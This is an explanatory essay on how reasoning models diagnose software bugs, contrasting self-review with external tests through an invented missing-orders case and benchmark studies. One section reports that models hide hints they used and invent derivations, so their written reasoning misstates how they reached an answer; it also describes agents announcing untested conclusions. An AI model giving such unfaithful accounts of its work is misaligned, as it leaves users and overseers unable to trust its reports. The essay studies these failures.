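# How language models accept and reject explanations they have not tested

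## What a reasoning model does when it looks for the cause of a bug

Many programmers now hand part of their debugging to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long working text before they answer. In that text a model may propose a cause, argue against it, propose another and return to the first, all before anyone has run a test. Its answer may then present one of these causes as established. How much to trust such an answer depends largely on whether it draws on any fact from outside the working text.

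### Text, traces and actions

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A sentence the model wrote enters the next calculation in much the same way as a sentence from the user or a line from a log file, so a wrong remark becomes part of the input for whatever the model writes next.

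The working text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that models solved simple logic and maths problems better when the prompt contained worked reasoning or just asked the model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to produce such text without being asked. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw traces, so users generally see a summary at most.

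An agent is a model that can also take actions, such as running commands, and read the results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent works. The software assembles a prompt, and the model generates a response. If the response contains a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include many such rounds, and OpenAI says it always ends with a message to the user. The loop itself does not require any of the actions to be relevant to the claims in that message.

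Much of the back-and-forth in traces comes from training. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a full account of one case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers applied reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more probable, to a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A rule-based grader compared a mathematical answer with the known result, or ran a submitted program on prepared test cases, and gave a further reward for the required layout. How strongly training raised or lowered the probability of answer *i* depended on its advantage,

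$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

which is its reward measured against the rewards of the other answers to the same question. Apart from the points for layout, this is an outcome reward: a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer or program passes a grader. Nobody graded the steps in between.

During training, the model's accuracy on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. The count of ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. The engineers doubled the permitted length at about step 8,200, which may have contributed to the last rise. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that "wait"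 and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders.

The competition problems used in this training contain everything needed to solve them, so a model can find its mistake by rereading and recalculating. But the fact that explains a fault in a running system may be in a table that nobody has looked at.

A model can check its reasoning in two ways. An external check is an action whose result the model does not write itself, such as running a test, a query or a program. In a self-check, or reflection, the model reviews its own reasoning without new information from outside. A trace can make a self-check sound like an external one. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* includes a sample trace about a small Python class for looking up words, in which the line "Let me test this logic" is followed by calls to the class, their results and the verdict that it should work. The model wrote both the calls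 and the results, so this was a self-check. That is probably good enough for a few lines of simple code, but self-checks mostly confirm what the model had already written, and a longer program has more places where they could confirm a mistake.

### The missing orders

The following case is invented. A shop's nightly report shows 1,037 orders for the day, but the shop's database holds 1,040. The report program reads a copy of the database. The copy takes in orders during the day, and every evening a refresh job adds any it has missed. The report program then filters the orders by date, removes duplicates and counts the rest. A programmer gives an agent the code, the configuration files and a list of the three missing orders, and asks for the cause.

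A reasoning loop is a return to an explanation or step already rejected, in the same or different words, with no new information. For example, a model looking for the cause of three missing orders first considers a date cut-off that loses orders close to midnight. It rejects this because the orders came in at noon. It then considers whether the program took them for duplicates, and rejects that because their identifiers are unique. The third explanation is a stale copy of the data, which it rejects because the copy is refreshed every evening. With no explanations left, the model returns to the cut-off and considers time zones, finds again that noon is too far from midnight, and goes back to duplicates.

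This trace contains three kinds of statement that look alike but are not equally well supported. The times and identifiers of the orders are observations from the shop's records. Other statements are remembered from training, such as the claim that schedulers of this sort usually raise an alarm when a job fails, which may not be true of the shop's scheduler. The rest are the model's own unconfirmed guesses. *LogicHunter* (2026), a system in which a model looks for defects in agent software, gives the model tools to check its hypotheses against the program's actual state instead of relying on what it remembers from training.

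A reasoning model can mistake a guess for an observation. UCSD's *CSE 15L, Spring 2010* (2010), a programming course page, calls "The program printed 42" an observation and "The program worked" an interpretation. The refresh is also an interpretation. The model observed a configuration file entry that schedules a job for each evening, and guessed that the job did its work on this particular evening.

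By now the model has accepted four statements: the orders were lost at the date filter, at the removal of duplicates or at the copy; the filter did not lose them; the removal of duplicates did not lose them; and the copy did not lose them. These contradict each other, so at least one is false, but logic alone can't determine which. The first could be false if the list of possible causes is incomplete. More reasoning can help if the model checks where each statement came from, because it can then notice that nobody confirmed the refresh. If it takes all four as given, it can reason for pages without getting any closer to the cause.

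A query for the three orders after each stage settles the matter, because the explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | In the copy | After the date filter | After removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: date cut-off | present | absent | absent |
| B: duplicate removal | present | present | absent |
| C: stale copy | absent | absent | absent |

A discriminating test is an external check whose likely result differs between the competing explanations. Here the query finds all three orders in the database and none in the copy. The job's log shows that the refresh had failed that evening. The programmer runs the job by hand and produces the report again, and it shows 1,040. If the orders had come through every stage, the list of explanations would have been at fault. If the agent had skipped the query and named the date cut-off as the cause, its answer would have been an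 untested conclusion, which is one stated as established although no external check bears on it.

### Why a written rejection may not be the real one

The reason the trace gives for dropping explanation C may not be what made the model drop it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) treats the visible trace as a verbal account of the model's internal computation that may omit or distort information that influenced the answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) collects examples. When experimenters include the correct answer in a prompt as a hint, models often invent a derivation that reaches it and don't mention the hint. Models also correct some mistakes without saying so, which leaves an error in the written steps that doesn't affect the answer.

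Researchers disagree about how faithfully a reasoning trace shows how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine cites a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to maths questions. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains that the company's model reasons as a human would, and the researchers interviewed accept that results on small open models may not carry over to the newest ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points to evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task. A long diagnosis may well be such a task, but a reader can't tell from a single trace whether it was. It is sensible to treat "the copy is refreshed every evening" as a claim to test, because the query that checks it returns the same rows whether or not the trace was faithful.

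### Scientific debugging

Programmers had a method for finding the cause of a bug long before they had language models. *Scientific Debugging*, a textbook chapter by Zeller, explains that when a program fails, the programmer's understanding of it is also wrong, so the programmer must explore it like a natural phenomenon. The programmer forms an explanation that fits the failure, derives a prediction from it, and tests the prediction with an experiment. If the prediction holds, the programmer makes the explanation more precise. If the prediction fails, the programmer replaces the explanation with one that fits every earlier observation, including those from the failed experiments.

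His worked example is a sorting program that receives 11 and 14 and prints 0 and 11. He first confirms in a debugger that the first value in memory is zero. The code makes this almost certain, but if it were wrong, he could spend hours looking in the wrong place. The evening refresh is the same kind of statement. Next he supposes that the data are still correct when the sorting function begins, in which case it should have two numbers and a size of 2. The debugger shows three numbers and a size of 3, so he rejects that explanation. He sets the size to 2 by hand, and the output is correct. Finally, he fixes the line that passes the wrong size, and the failure disappears.

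Even a careful reading of the code would not have completed that proof. Zeller (2005) argues in *When Abstraction Fails* that deduction cannot verify a cause, and that doing so takes at least two experiments, one with the suspected cause and one without. In the case of the orders, the query had only shown where the loss occurred. The two experiments were the faulty report and the report after the repeated refresh.

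Zeller also recommends writing the steps down, and compares debugging without a logbook to playing the code-breaking game Mastermind from memory. For problems that look simple, he allows up to ten minutes of quick thinking before switching to the formal method. A reasoning trace resembles such a logbook, except that a model can fill in the observations itself without running a test.

The system in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) asks a language model for a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment. A debugger or test run carries out the experiment, and the system adds the real result to the prompt. The model then judges whether the hypothesis is supported, rejected or still undecided. *LogicHunter* adds a rule that the model may use its tools during the investigation but may not give a verdict until it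 ends. External results alone do not make debugging scientific, though. *Scientific Debugging*, a note by the programmer ezyang on the models of early 2025, describes agents that try random fixes and rerun the test suite after each one without examining the assumption that was wrong.

### Cheap, costly and impossible checks

The query for the three orders takes seconds and changes nothing. Other checks take hours or need machines that the agent cannot reach, and some are no longer possible. For example, if the next evening's refresh succeeds before anyone looks at the stale copy, it fills in the copy and erases its earlier state. Without a log, the agent can then conclude at most that the stale copy is the most probable cause.

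*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents diagnose bugs when a diagnosis is hard to test. It uses 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. An agent received the incident report, evidence such as logs, and the code from before the repair, and had to name the blocks of code at fault. Such failures are hard to reproduce, and there is often no easy pass/fail check for a diagnosis. But even when agents had a runnable system, they sometimes gave up on testing because they set out to reproduce the whole incident when a small check of one component might have been enough.

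OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 72.6% of the faulty blocks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%, though both reached about 85% of the right files. When the bug report named the faulty method but included no usable stack trace (the list of function calls active at a crash), Astra found 94.8% of the blocks. When the bug report had no usable stack trace and named no relevant code, Astra found 65.6%.

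Jiang and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to early commitment: an agent finds a plausible spot and keeps elaborating on it. In only 26 of 124 runs (21%) did the final diagnosis lie entirely outside the first two source files the agent opened. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those runs came from a setup used with two older models, and an agent that opens the right file at the start has no mistake to correct. Individual cases are better evidence. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, the decisive error message was in a log that the agent opened early in both successful and failed runs. In the successful runs it searched the log for the word "Exception", while in the failed runs it read particular lines or searched for entries about leader election, and found only errors unrelated to the failure.

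## Choosing between more reasoning and a test

After reading a bug report, a model can keep reasoning, or it can open a file, query a database or run a program. Reasoning is sometimes enough. In the missing-orders case, the prompt contains the date filter's code and the times of the three orders, so the model can work out that an order from noon passes the filter. But the prompt doesn't show whether the refresh job worked on a particular evening. Code shows what a program would do in given circumstances, and a diagnosis often depends on what the circumstances were.

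Opening a file is also an external check, because the file's contents do not come from the model. In their study of distributed systems, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, 66 bug reports that named neither the faulty file nor the faulty function. The model named 21.1% of the faulty functions without access to the code, probably from clues in the reports and general knowledge of the projects, and 46.7% with access.

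### The cost of staying inside the trace

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between acting and reasoning. Actions take time, and their output uses up the limited amount of text a model can take in. Reasoning avoids the wait, but it starts from the model's understanding of the program, and if that understanding is wrong, later steps build on the mistake. The paper defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use outside feedback. By this definition, overthinking depends on whether the model acts and reads the result rather than on how long it reasons, so a model that announces a fix after two sentences and never runs it is overthinking.

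The paper tests 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues in which an agent has to change a project's code so that its tests pass. All the models used the same agent software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each run and scored it from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the fix had worked. The signs of overthinking were long planning without action, issuing several dependent actions at once without waiting for results, and ending a run based on a prediction. Four human experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. The paper gives the total number of runs as 4,018 in one place and 3,908 in another.

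Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the other models. Each additional point was associated with resolving a smaller share of issues, by about 8 percentage points for reasoning models and about 16 for the others. This doesn't show that overthinking causes failure, because in the two model families that Cuadron and colleagues compared by size, the small models had the higher scores, and they may just be worse at everything.

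A comparison between runs of the same model on the same issues is more convincing. OpenAI's o1, set to low reasoning effort, resolved 21.0% of the issues for $400. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each issue and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it resolved 27.3% for $800. With three runs to choose from, it resolved 30.3% for $1,200, slightly more than the 29.1% that o1 resolved in a single run at high effort for $1,400. So the score does pick out better runs. Some of the gain may be trivial, though, because an agent that quits without applying any fix gets a 10, and anyone would discard such a run.

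The same paper contains evidence that less thinking is not always better. At high effort, o1 resolved more issues than at low effort and had a lower average overthinking score (2.43 against 2.77). The way the model called its tools mattered more. When o1 at high effort used its built-in function-calling format, it resolved 47.7% of the issues instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains the increase, because it raised o1's result only from 36% to 41% on a separate benchmark of multi-step function calling.

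A low score indicates only that the agent acted and waited for the result, which it can do without learning anything about the cause. One example in the judge's instructions is an agent that applies the same fix three times and gets the same error each time. The correct score for it is 0, with the explanation "Stuck in a loop is good".

None of these models is newer than January 2025, so the averages are weak evidence about current models. More recent evidence suggests that models now differ widely in how readily they run a test, and that for some bugs running one makes little difference.

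### Where reading the code is enough

Language models have become much better at working out what a piece of code does. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what running a program still adds. They report that on a benchmark of Python functions with 3 to 13 lines, earlier models predicted 46% to 81% of the outputs correctly, while recent reasoning models predict 93% to 98%.

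The researchers took correct solutions to exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and introduced a fault into a single line: a number off by one, a wrong operator, a wrong comparison or negation, the wrong variable, or a constant in place of the returned result. This produced 610 faulty programs. Because the models had probably seen many of the solutions in training, the researchers also rewrote each program in up to five ways that didn't change its behaviour, such as renaming variables or restructuring loops, which produced another 3,022 programs.

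Each agent received the description of the exercise and the faulty program, and had to name the faulty line. In the first condition, it had no tools. In the second, it could run its own scripts and use an interactive debugger, which pauses a program so the user can step through it and look at its variables. The third condition added an instruction to gather runtime evidence before deciding. The agents used Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, both from OpenAI, and Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The table shows how often they found the fault in the rewritten programs, with the cost of 1,000 diagnoses in brackets.

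| Model | No tools | Optional tools | Encouraged tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 96.7% ($0.32) | 98.2% ($0.38) | 98.8% ($1.60) |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% ($3.41) | 99.9% ($5.30) | 99.9% ($13.98) |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% ($7.65) | 99.1% ($18.92) | 99.2% ($26.06) |

On the original programs, all three models found at least 98.2% of the faults without running anything. A model that only reads the code is usually right about bugs like these. Sol 6.1 gained nothing from the tools and took nearly eight times as long when encouraged to use them.

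For the other two models, running the program removed more than 60% of the errors that remained. Many of those errors came from double negations, which two of the rewriting recipes added to conditions. In about 70% of the new mistakes on these programs, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 blamed a doubly negated condition, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. These conditions look like a fault to a reader who knows the program has one, but a single run shows that they behave as intended.

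Encouraging Luna 6 to use tools multiplied its token use by 27, but this added only $1.28 per 1,000 diagnoses and produced 21 additional correct ones, at about six cents each. With optional tools, Luna 6 got 15 additional correct diagnoses for six cents in total. Qwen 3.8 got its whole gain from optional tools, at a little under a dollar per additional correct diagnosis. Whether the extra spending is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis.

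When tools were available, the newer models differed in how often they used them. Sol 6.1 ran a script in over 98% of its attempts on the rewritten programs, although it had almost no errors left to remove. Luna 6 used no tool in 88% of its attempts. None of the three models used the debugger in more than about 6% of attempts, because running the program on a chosen input gave them most of the information they needed. At most a quarter of the scripts compared the result with an expected value. The rest only printed output for the model to inspect, even though every exercise came with examples of correct results.

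Daxerer and colleagues caution that their findings do not carry over directly to projects with many files, incomplete specifications or faults that involve several statements. The faulty programs had a median of 12 to 14 lines. Each came with an exact description of what it should do, and the prompt stated that there was one bug. The faults were partly realistic, since four of the five kinds match patterns that account for a quarter of the bugs in a large collection from real Python projects. But an injected fault is always in the code the model is shown. The missing orders were caused by a job that failed one evening, so an agent could read every line of the report program correctly without finding the fault.

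### Where it is not

In ZooKeeper-2845, one of the bugs that Jiang and colleagues collected, a server restarts with a transaction that the other servers lack. The bug report is mostly about how the servers elect a leader and form a quorum, the majority that has to agree. Agents often searched only the directory named "quorum". The fault is one directory higher, in the function that shuts down a server. That function leaves the database in memory, so outdated data can survive the restart.

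Two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex began with similar searches. In one, the agent then read the code that synchronises servers and blamed that code. In the other, it also searched for the words "clear" and "shutdown" and found the function responsible. The first agent's explanation was coherent but wrong, and more reasoning about synchronisation would have added detail without correcting it.

An agent unsure of its answer to a LeetCode exercise can run one of the examples and check the result. Distributed systems often have no such check, and some of the agents set out to reproduce a whole incident and then gave up on testing. Reproducing ZooKeeper-2845 would take several servers, a write that reaches only one of them, and restarts in the right order. A smaller test might start one server, shut it down, and check whether its database is still in memory. That would confirm the decisive step, and the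 agent could reason about the rest.

The prompts also told the agents to avoid long-running integration tests and to favour light inspection of the code, so the benchmark can't show how often agents would skip testing without those instructions. It does show how much a reliable check at the end would help. Each agent tried each bug three times. Always picking the best of the three diagnoses would have raised the share of faulty blocks found by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and by 6.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. These gains are modest, and choosing among finished diagnoses can't help when all three are wrong. A test in the middle of the investigation could help more, because it might redirect the search.

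A wrong diagnosis can also be worse than none. In a small trial, Jiang and colleagues asked an agent to repair six of the bugs, with three attempts per bug under each condition. The agent edited the faulty block in 9 of 18 attempts with a good diagnosis, 2 with no diagnosis, and none with a bad one. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the pattern of early commitment, since a bad diagnosis gives the agent a wrong place to start.

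More activity does not by itself improve results. Astra and Opus 5.5 had the best results with the fewest rounds, about nine per run. Kimi K2.6, an open model, needed 66 rounds per run, and the share of blocks it found was about ten percentage points lower.

### Why running something is not enough

*Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows one bug through several attempts to debug it. Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, has a function that works out which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. For models nested inside other models, the function reported dependencies that did not exist. The only symptom was a matrix with some wrong entries.

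An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a script that reproduced the wrong matrix, changed the code on a guess, and ran the script again. The matrix was the same, so the agent started changing something else. Each run was an external check, but the script could only show that the fault was still there, which would have been true under any of the remaining explanations.

A second agent used Python's standard debugger to set a breakpoint, a mark at which the program pauses, and then step forward a line at a time. After 29 interactions without clear progress, it gave up on the debugger and decided to write a more focused script. It had seen plenty of the program's internal state, but only in fragments, and it had not said beforehand which values would support or contradict each explanation.

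Xiang and colleagues contrast this with a session that uses their tool, which records each function call with its inputs and result. The record shows that a function called `_cstack` receives correct matrices and returns a wrong one, so the fault must be inside it. The agent then sets a breakpoint that stops the program only when the function is handling a nested model, and finds a block of ones where the second matrix's values should be. These two observations identify the fault, which the other session had not done in 29 steps. With this tool, a basic agent resolved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified at an average cost of $1.28 per issue.

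A much larger experiment suggests the same conclusion. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORECAST, a program that compares failing runs with passing ones. The paper's example is a small function that should return the middle one of three numbers, `x`, `y` and `z`, but has a faulty line that returns `y`. A failing test and a passing test both execute that line, so its location alone doesn't explain the failure. In the failing run `y` is smaller than `x`, but in the passing run the two are equal, so returning `y` happens to be correct.

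FORECAST looks for such differences automatically. It runs the failing tests and the passing tests that go through the same code, and records which branches they take, how values compare and which functions they call. At each function where the two groups diverge, it selects the condition that best separates them. It then adds these conditions, in the order they occur, to the bug report the agent receives. This step uses no language model and takes a median of 40 minutes of computing time per issue.

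The evaluation covered 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, with five agents and two models. With the added diagnosis, the share of resolved issues rose from 48.5% to 70.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 31.2% to 56.1% for Qwen3.5. To find out where the gain came from, Smytzek and colleagues also gave the agents the diagnosis of a different issue, and the agents resolved about as many issues as with no diagnosis. Most of the gain also disappeared when the agents received the right conditions in random order, or only the locations. The gain therefore came mostly from the account of how the failing runs diverge, not from a longer prompt or a pointer to the right file.

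RepairAgent, one of the five agents, already ran the tests from which FORECAST derives its diagnosis, yet it gained the most. A test result by itself shows only whether the test passed or failed.

The gain would probably be smaller in everyday use. FORECAST needs a test that reproduces the failure. Here it used the developers' tests from the benchmark, but a programmer with a new bug report often has no such test. Both models are also weaker than the current best, and Sol 6.1's results on short programs suggest that a stronger model might gain less. FORECAST finds conditions that occur with the failure, but it doesn't prove that they cause it, because it never changes one to see whether the failure disappears. That is the second of the two experiments that Zeller, a co-author, asks for.

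### A discriminating test for the missing orders

The agent in the shop has three explanations: the date cut-off (A), the removal of duplicates (B) and the stale copy (C). Before running anything, it can write down what each explanation predicts for each check it might make:

| Check | A: date cut-off | B: duplicate removal | C: stale copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the report again at once | 1,037 | 1,037 | 1,037 |
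| Run the date filter alone on an order from noon | drops it | keeps it | keeps it |
| Look for the three orders in the copy | present | present | absent |
| Look for them after every stage | lost at the filter | lost at duplicate removal | lost at the copy |
| Run the refresh, then the report | 1,037 | 1,037 | 1,040 |

The first row is the check that the Astropy agent kept making. All three explanations predict the same number, so the result can't help choose between them. The check is worth running once to confirm that the fault is there, but repeating it is a waste of time.

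For the other rows, a little arithmetic shows how much each check is likely to achieve. Suppose that there are *n* explanations, all equally likely, and that the possible results of a check sort them into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_k$. The true explanation is in group *j* with probability $n_j/n$, and in that case $n_j$ explanations are left. The expected number left is therefore

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j}{n}\, n_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} n_j^2$$

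Running the report again puts all three explanations in one group and leaves 9/3 = 3. Looking in the copy separates C from A and B and leaves (1 + 4)/3, or about 1.7. Looking after every stage puts each explanation in its own group and leaves 1. The formula assumes every check gives a clear, reliable result. How much a real result should change the agent's belief also depends on how often the check gives a misleading result.

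The last row scores the same as looking in the copy, but it is a worse place to start because running the refresh changes the data. If the report then shows 1,040, the copy was probably stale, but nobody can examine the stale version any more. The agent should run the read-only query first, save the result, and then run the refresh.

The agent can compare passing and failing runs here too, by adding to its query three orders from the same hour that did reach the report. If the query finds these three in the copy but not the missing ones, something did go wrong at the copy. If it finds none of the six, the query is probably wrong, perhaps because it looks in the wrong table. A query for the missing orders alone would return nothing in either case, so the agent might mistake an error in the query for proof that something went wrong at the copy.

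A result may also match none of the predictions. If two of the orders are missing from the copy and the date filter removes the third, there are probably two faults.

An agent that is already convinced of one explanation tends to choose a different kind of test, which is to change the code and see whether the fault goes away. Suppose the agent believes the date cut-off is causing the fault, moves it by an hour and runs the report again. The result is still 1,037, and the agent may now start adjusting time zones. The outcome is worse if it makes the change the next day, after a successful refresh has filled in the missing orders. The report then shows 1,040, the change appears to have worked, and the shop has a needless edit in its code and a refresh job that can fail again. To catch this, the agent has to undo its change and run the report once more. If the result is still 1,040, the change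 did not fix the fault.

### When no test is possible

Suppose instead that nobody investigates until that successful refresh has completed the copy, and that the scheduler keeps no log. The agent might try to recreate the whole evening, using a copy of the database and making a refresh fail in the right way. Jiang and colleagues describe this mistake. Even if this produced a count of 1,037, it would show only that a failed refresh can cause the fault, which nobody doubts.

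The agent can still run smaller checks. It can pass the three orders through the date filter alone, then remove duplicates from that day's orders. If both steps keep all three, it has ruled out A and B by running the code, which is safer than relying on the argument about noon in its trace. It can also look for evidence of the failure elsewhere. For instance, the copy may record when each row arrived. If it shows that the three orders from Monday arrived on Tuesday evening, that would be nearly as good as the lost log. A backup from the night in question would be even better.

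An agent that can't run anything can still check an explanation by reading the code for evidence. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) describes a system that does this. A language model proposes a possible cause for each of several suspicious pieces of code. For each proposal that looks likely enough, a separate agent starts from that piece, follows the function calls related to the symptom, and collects evidence for or against the proposal. Another agent then compares the proposals with the evidence. Because each of these proposals is investigated separately, the system doesn't spend the whole search on the first plausible one.

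One example is a bug in HBase, a database system. HBase saves a safety copy of a table before restoring it. If the restoration fails, HBase should go back to the copy and then delete it, but the copy remained. After a failed restoration, HBase recovers the table and then raises an error to report the failure, which makes the program leave the function before it reaches the line that deletes the copy. A quick reader might miss this fault without following that path, because the line is present and the deleting function is correct. A system that formed hypotheses about the bug ranked the faulty function first, while an agent that explored the code without such hypotheses ranked it eighth and a plain text search ranked it 87th. On 591 bug reports, the system's rankings were 23% to 39% better than those of earlier techniques, measured by mean average precision.

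Reading was enough for the HBase bug because the whole path from failure to symptom is in the source code. For the missing orders, reading can only narrow the list of possible explanations. The agent can at least check its explanation against all the evidence it has, including the evidence that did not suggest it. If a stale copy caused the problem, every order the copy had not yet received that day should be missing from the report. If the shop's records show that some of those orders did reach the report, the explanation is probably wrong. Jiang and colleagues recommend something similar for distributed systems, where comparing exceptions, logs and documentation is often enough to refute a wrong diagnosis.

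The agent can also prepare a test for next time by adding a few lines to the report program that record the number of orders in the database, in the copy and after each later stage. If orders go missing again, the first drop in those numbers will show where, even if nobody looks until the following week.

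## Rejecting an explanation: what self-checks can and cannot do

In the missing-orders case, the model rejected the date cut-off (A), duplicate removal (B) and the stale copy (C). The rejection of C was wrong, but it reads as well in the trace as the other two. A sound rejection needs evidence that would have looked different if the explanation were true, and the model had none for C. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes this requirement exact.

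### What a justified rejection requires

Write *H* for an explanation and *E* for a piece of evidence. In odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The odds of an explanation are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.5 means odds of 1. New evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. To reject an explanation, an agent needs evidence with a ratio far below 1. Such evidence would be surprising if the explanation were true.

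Suppose a model gives an explanation a probability of 0.5, then rereads its own reasoning and endorses the explanation. If the model endorses 80% of true explanations and 70% of false ones when it rereads, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and the probability rises to 1.14/2.14, or 0.53. If the model endorses the explanation in five rereadings and multiplies the ratios, it gets a combined ratio of 1.95 and a probability of 0.66.

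That multiplication is valid only if the re-readings are independent of each other, both when the explanation is true and when it is false. A model that misreads a configuration file will probably misread it the same way next time. If all five re-readings always agree, five endorsements are as probable as one, and belief should stay at 0.53 however thorough the trace looks. Real re-readings probably fall somewhere between independence and complete agreement.

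Suppose the agent runs a test that comes out positive 95% of the time if the explanation is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises belief from 0.5 to 0.95. The same increase would take about 22 independent endorsements. The table also shows what happens when the re-reading or the test goes against the explanation.

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | Belief, starting from 0.5 |
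|---|---|---|---|---|
| One re-reading endorses | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| Five endorse, counted as independent | 33% | 17% | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Five endorse, but always agree | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| One re-reading objects | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| The test is positive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.95 |
| The test is negative | 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An objection from a re-reading like this one is no reason to drop an explanation. It lowers belief in the explanation from 0.5 to 0.4, so the explanation is still worth testing.

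The same arithmetic shows what went wrong with the missing orders. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 30% each to A, B and C, and 10% to an unlisted cause. A midnight cut-off would hardly ever lose an order from noon, and duplicate removal would hardly ever drop an order with a unique identifier. Suppose, then, that the order records are 50 times less probable under either A or B than under C or an unlisted cause. Dividing the 30% for A and the 30% for B by 50, then rescaling the total to 100%, gives about 1.5% each for A and B, 73% for C and 24% for an unlisted cause.

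The model then rejected C because a configuration file contained an entry scheduling the refresh. But the entry would be there whether or not the refresh worked that evening, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the probability of C should have stayed at 73%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the right ones for a given model and bug. But studies of mathematical reasoning give a rough idea of how often a model that has made a mistake finds it by looking again, which is the figure that matters most for self-checks.

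### How often looking again finds the mistake

In October 2023, before reasoning models appeared, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that language models often failed to improve their answers by reviewing them without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. Reasoning models review their own work far more, so that result is now mainly of historical interest.

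*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what models achieve by reviewing their own answers. The researchers collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model read each problem and the numbered lines of its trace, and listed every line that stated an answer or left only a trivial step to it. People checked 426 of the listed answers, from 100 traces, and accepted 94%. A rule-based program then marked each answer right or wrong.

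A reflection here is the text between one candidate answer and the next. In over 90% of reflections, the model repeated its previous answer, whether right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

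If most first answers are right, even a perfect checker will confirm most of them, so a confirmation rate of over 90% does not by itself show that a model checks badly. The correction rate among wrong answers is more useful. Kang and colleagues measured it in two small models, training versions of each with different numbers of successful corrections in their training data. After a wrong answer, the next one was right about 4% to 6% of the time, and including more successful corrections in training did not raise this rate.

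*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind DistDebug-Bench, looked at complete solutions. Reasoning models often solve a problem, then solve it again by another route in the same trace. The researchers compared the first solution with the later ones for five models on two benchmarks of hard mathematics and science questions, leaving out cases where both were right. In the remaining cases, the first was wrong and the later ones right 0.9% to 7.1% of the time, both were wrong 75.4% to 82.8% of the time, and the first was right and the later ones wrong 13.0% to 21.2% of the time. When the first solution was wrong, later ones corrected it roughly 1% to 8% of the time, close to the rate Kang and colleagues found.

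These figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that later solutions do more harm than good. They leave out the cases where everything went right, so 21.2% is not the chance that a model spoils a right answer. Kang and colleagues also found that final answers were slightly more accurate than first answers, which could not happen if models regularly replaced right answers with wrong ones. A model may write down a bad alternative and still report its first solution.

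The paper's title is short for "Forest of Errors", a set of trees that show how mistakes spread. To build them, a language model marked the errors in each trace and linked each one to the earlier error that had probably caused it. When the researchers corrected the error at the root of a tree, far fewer new errors followed, even if it had already done some damage, than when they corrected an error far out on a branch and left the root to produce more. In the missing-orders trace, the belief that the refresh worked is such a root, and it would remain if only the model's arithmetic about time zones were corrected.

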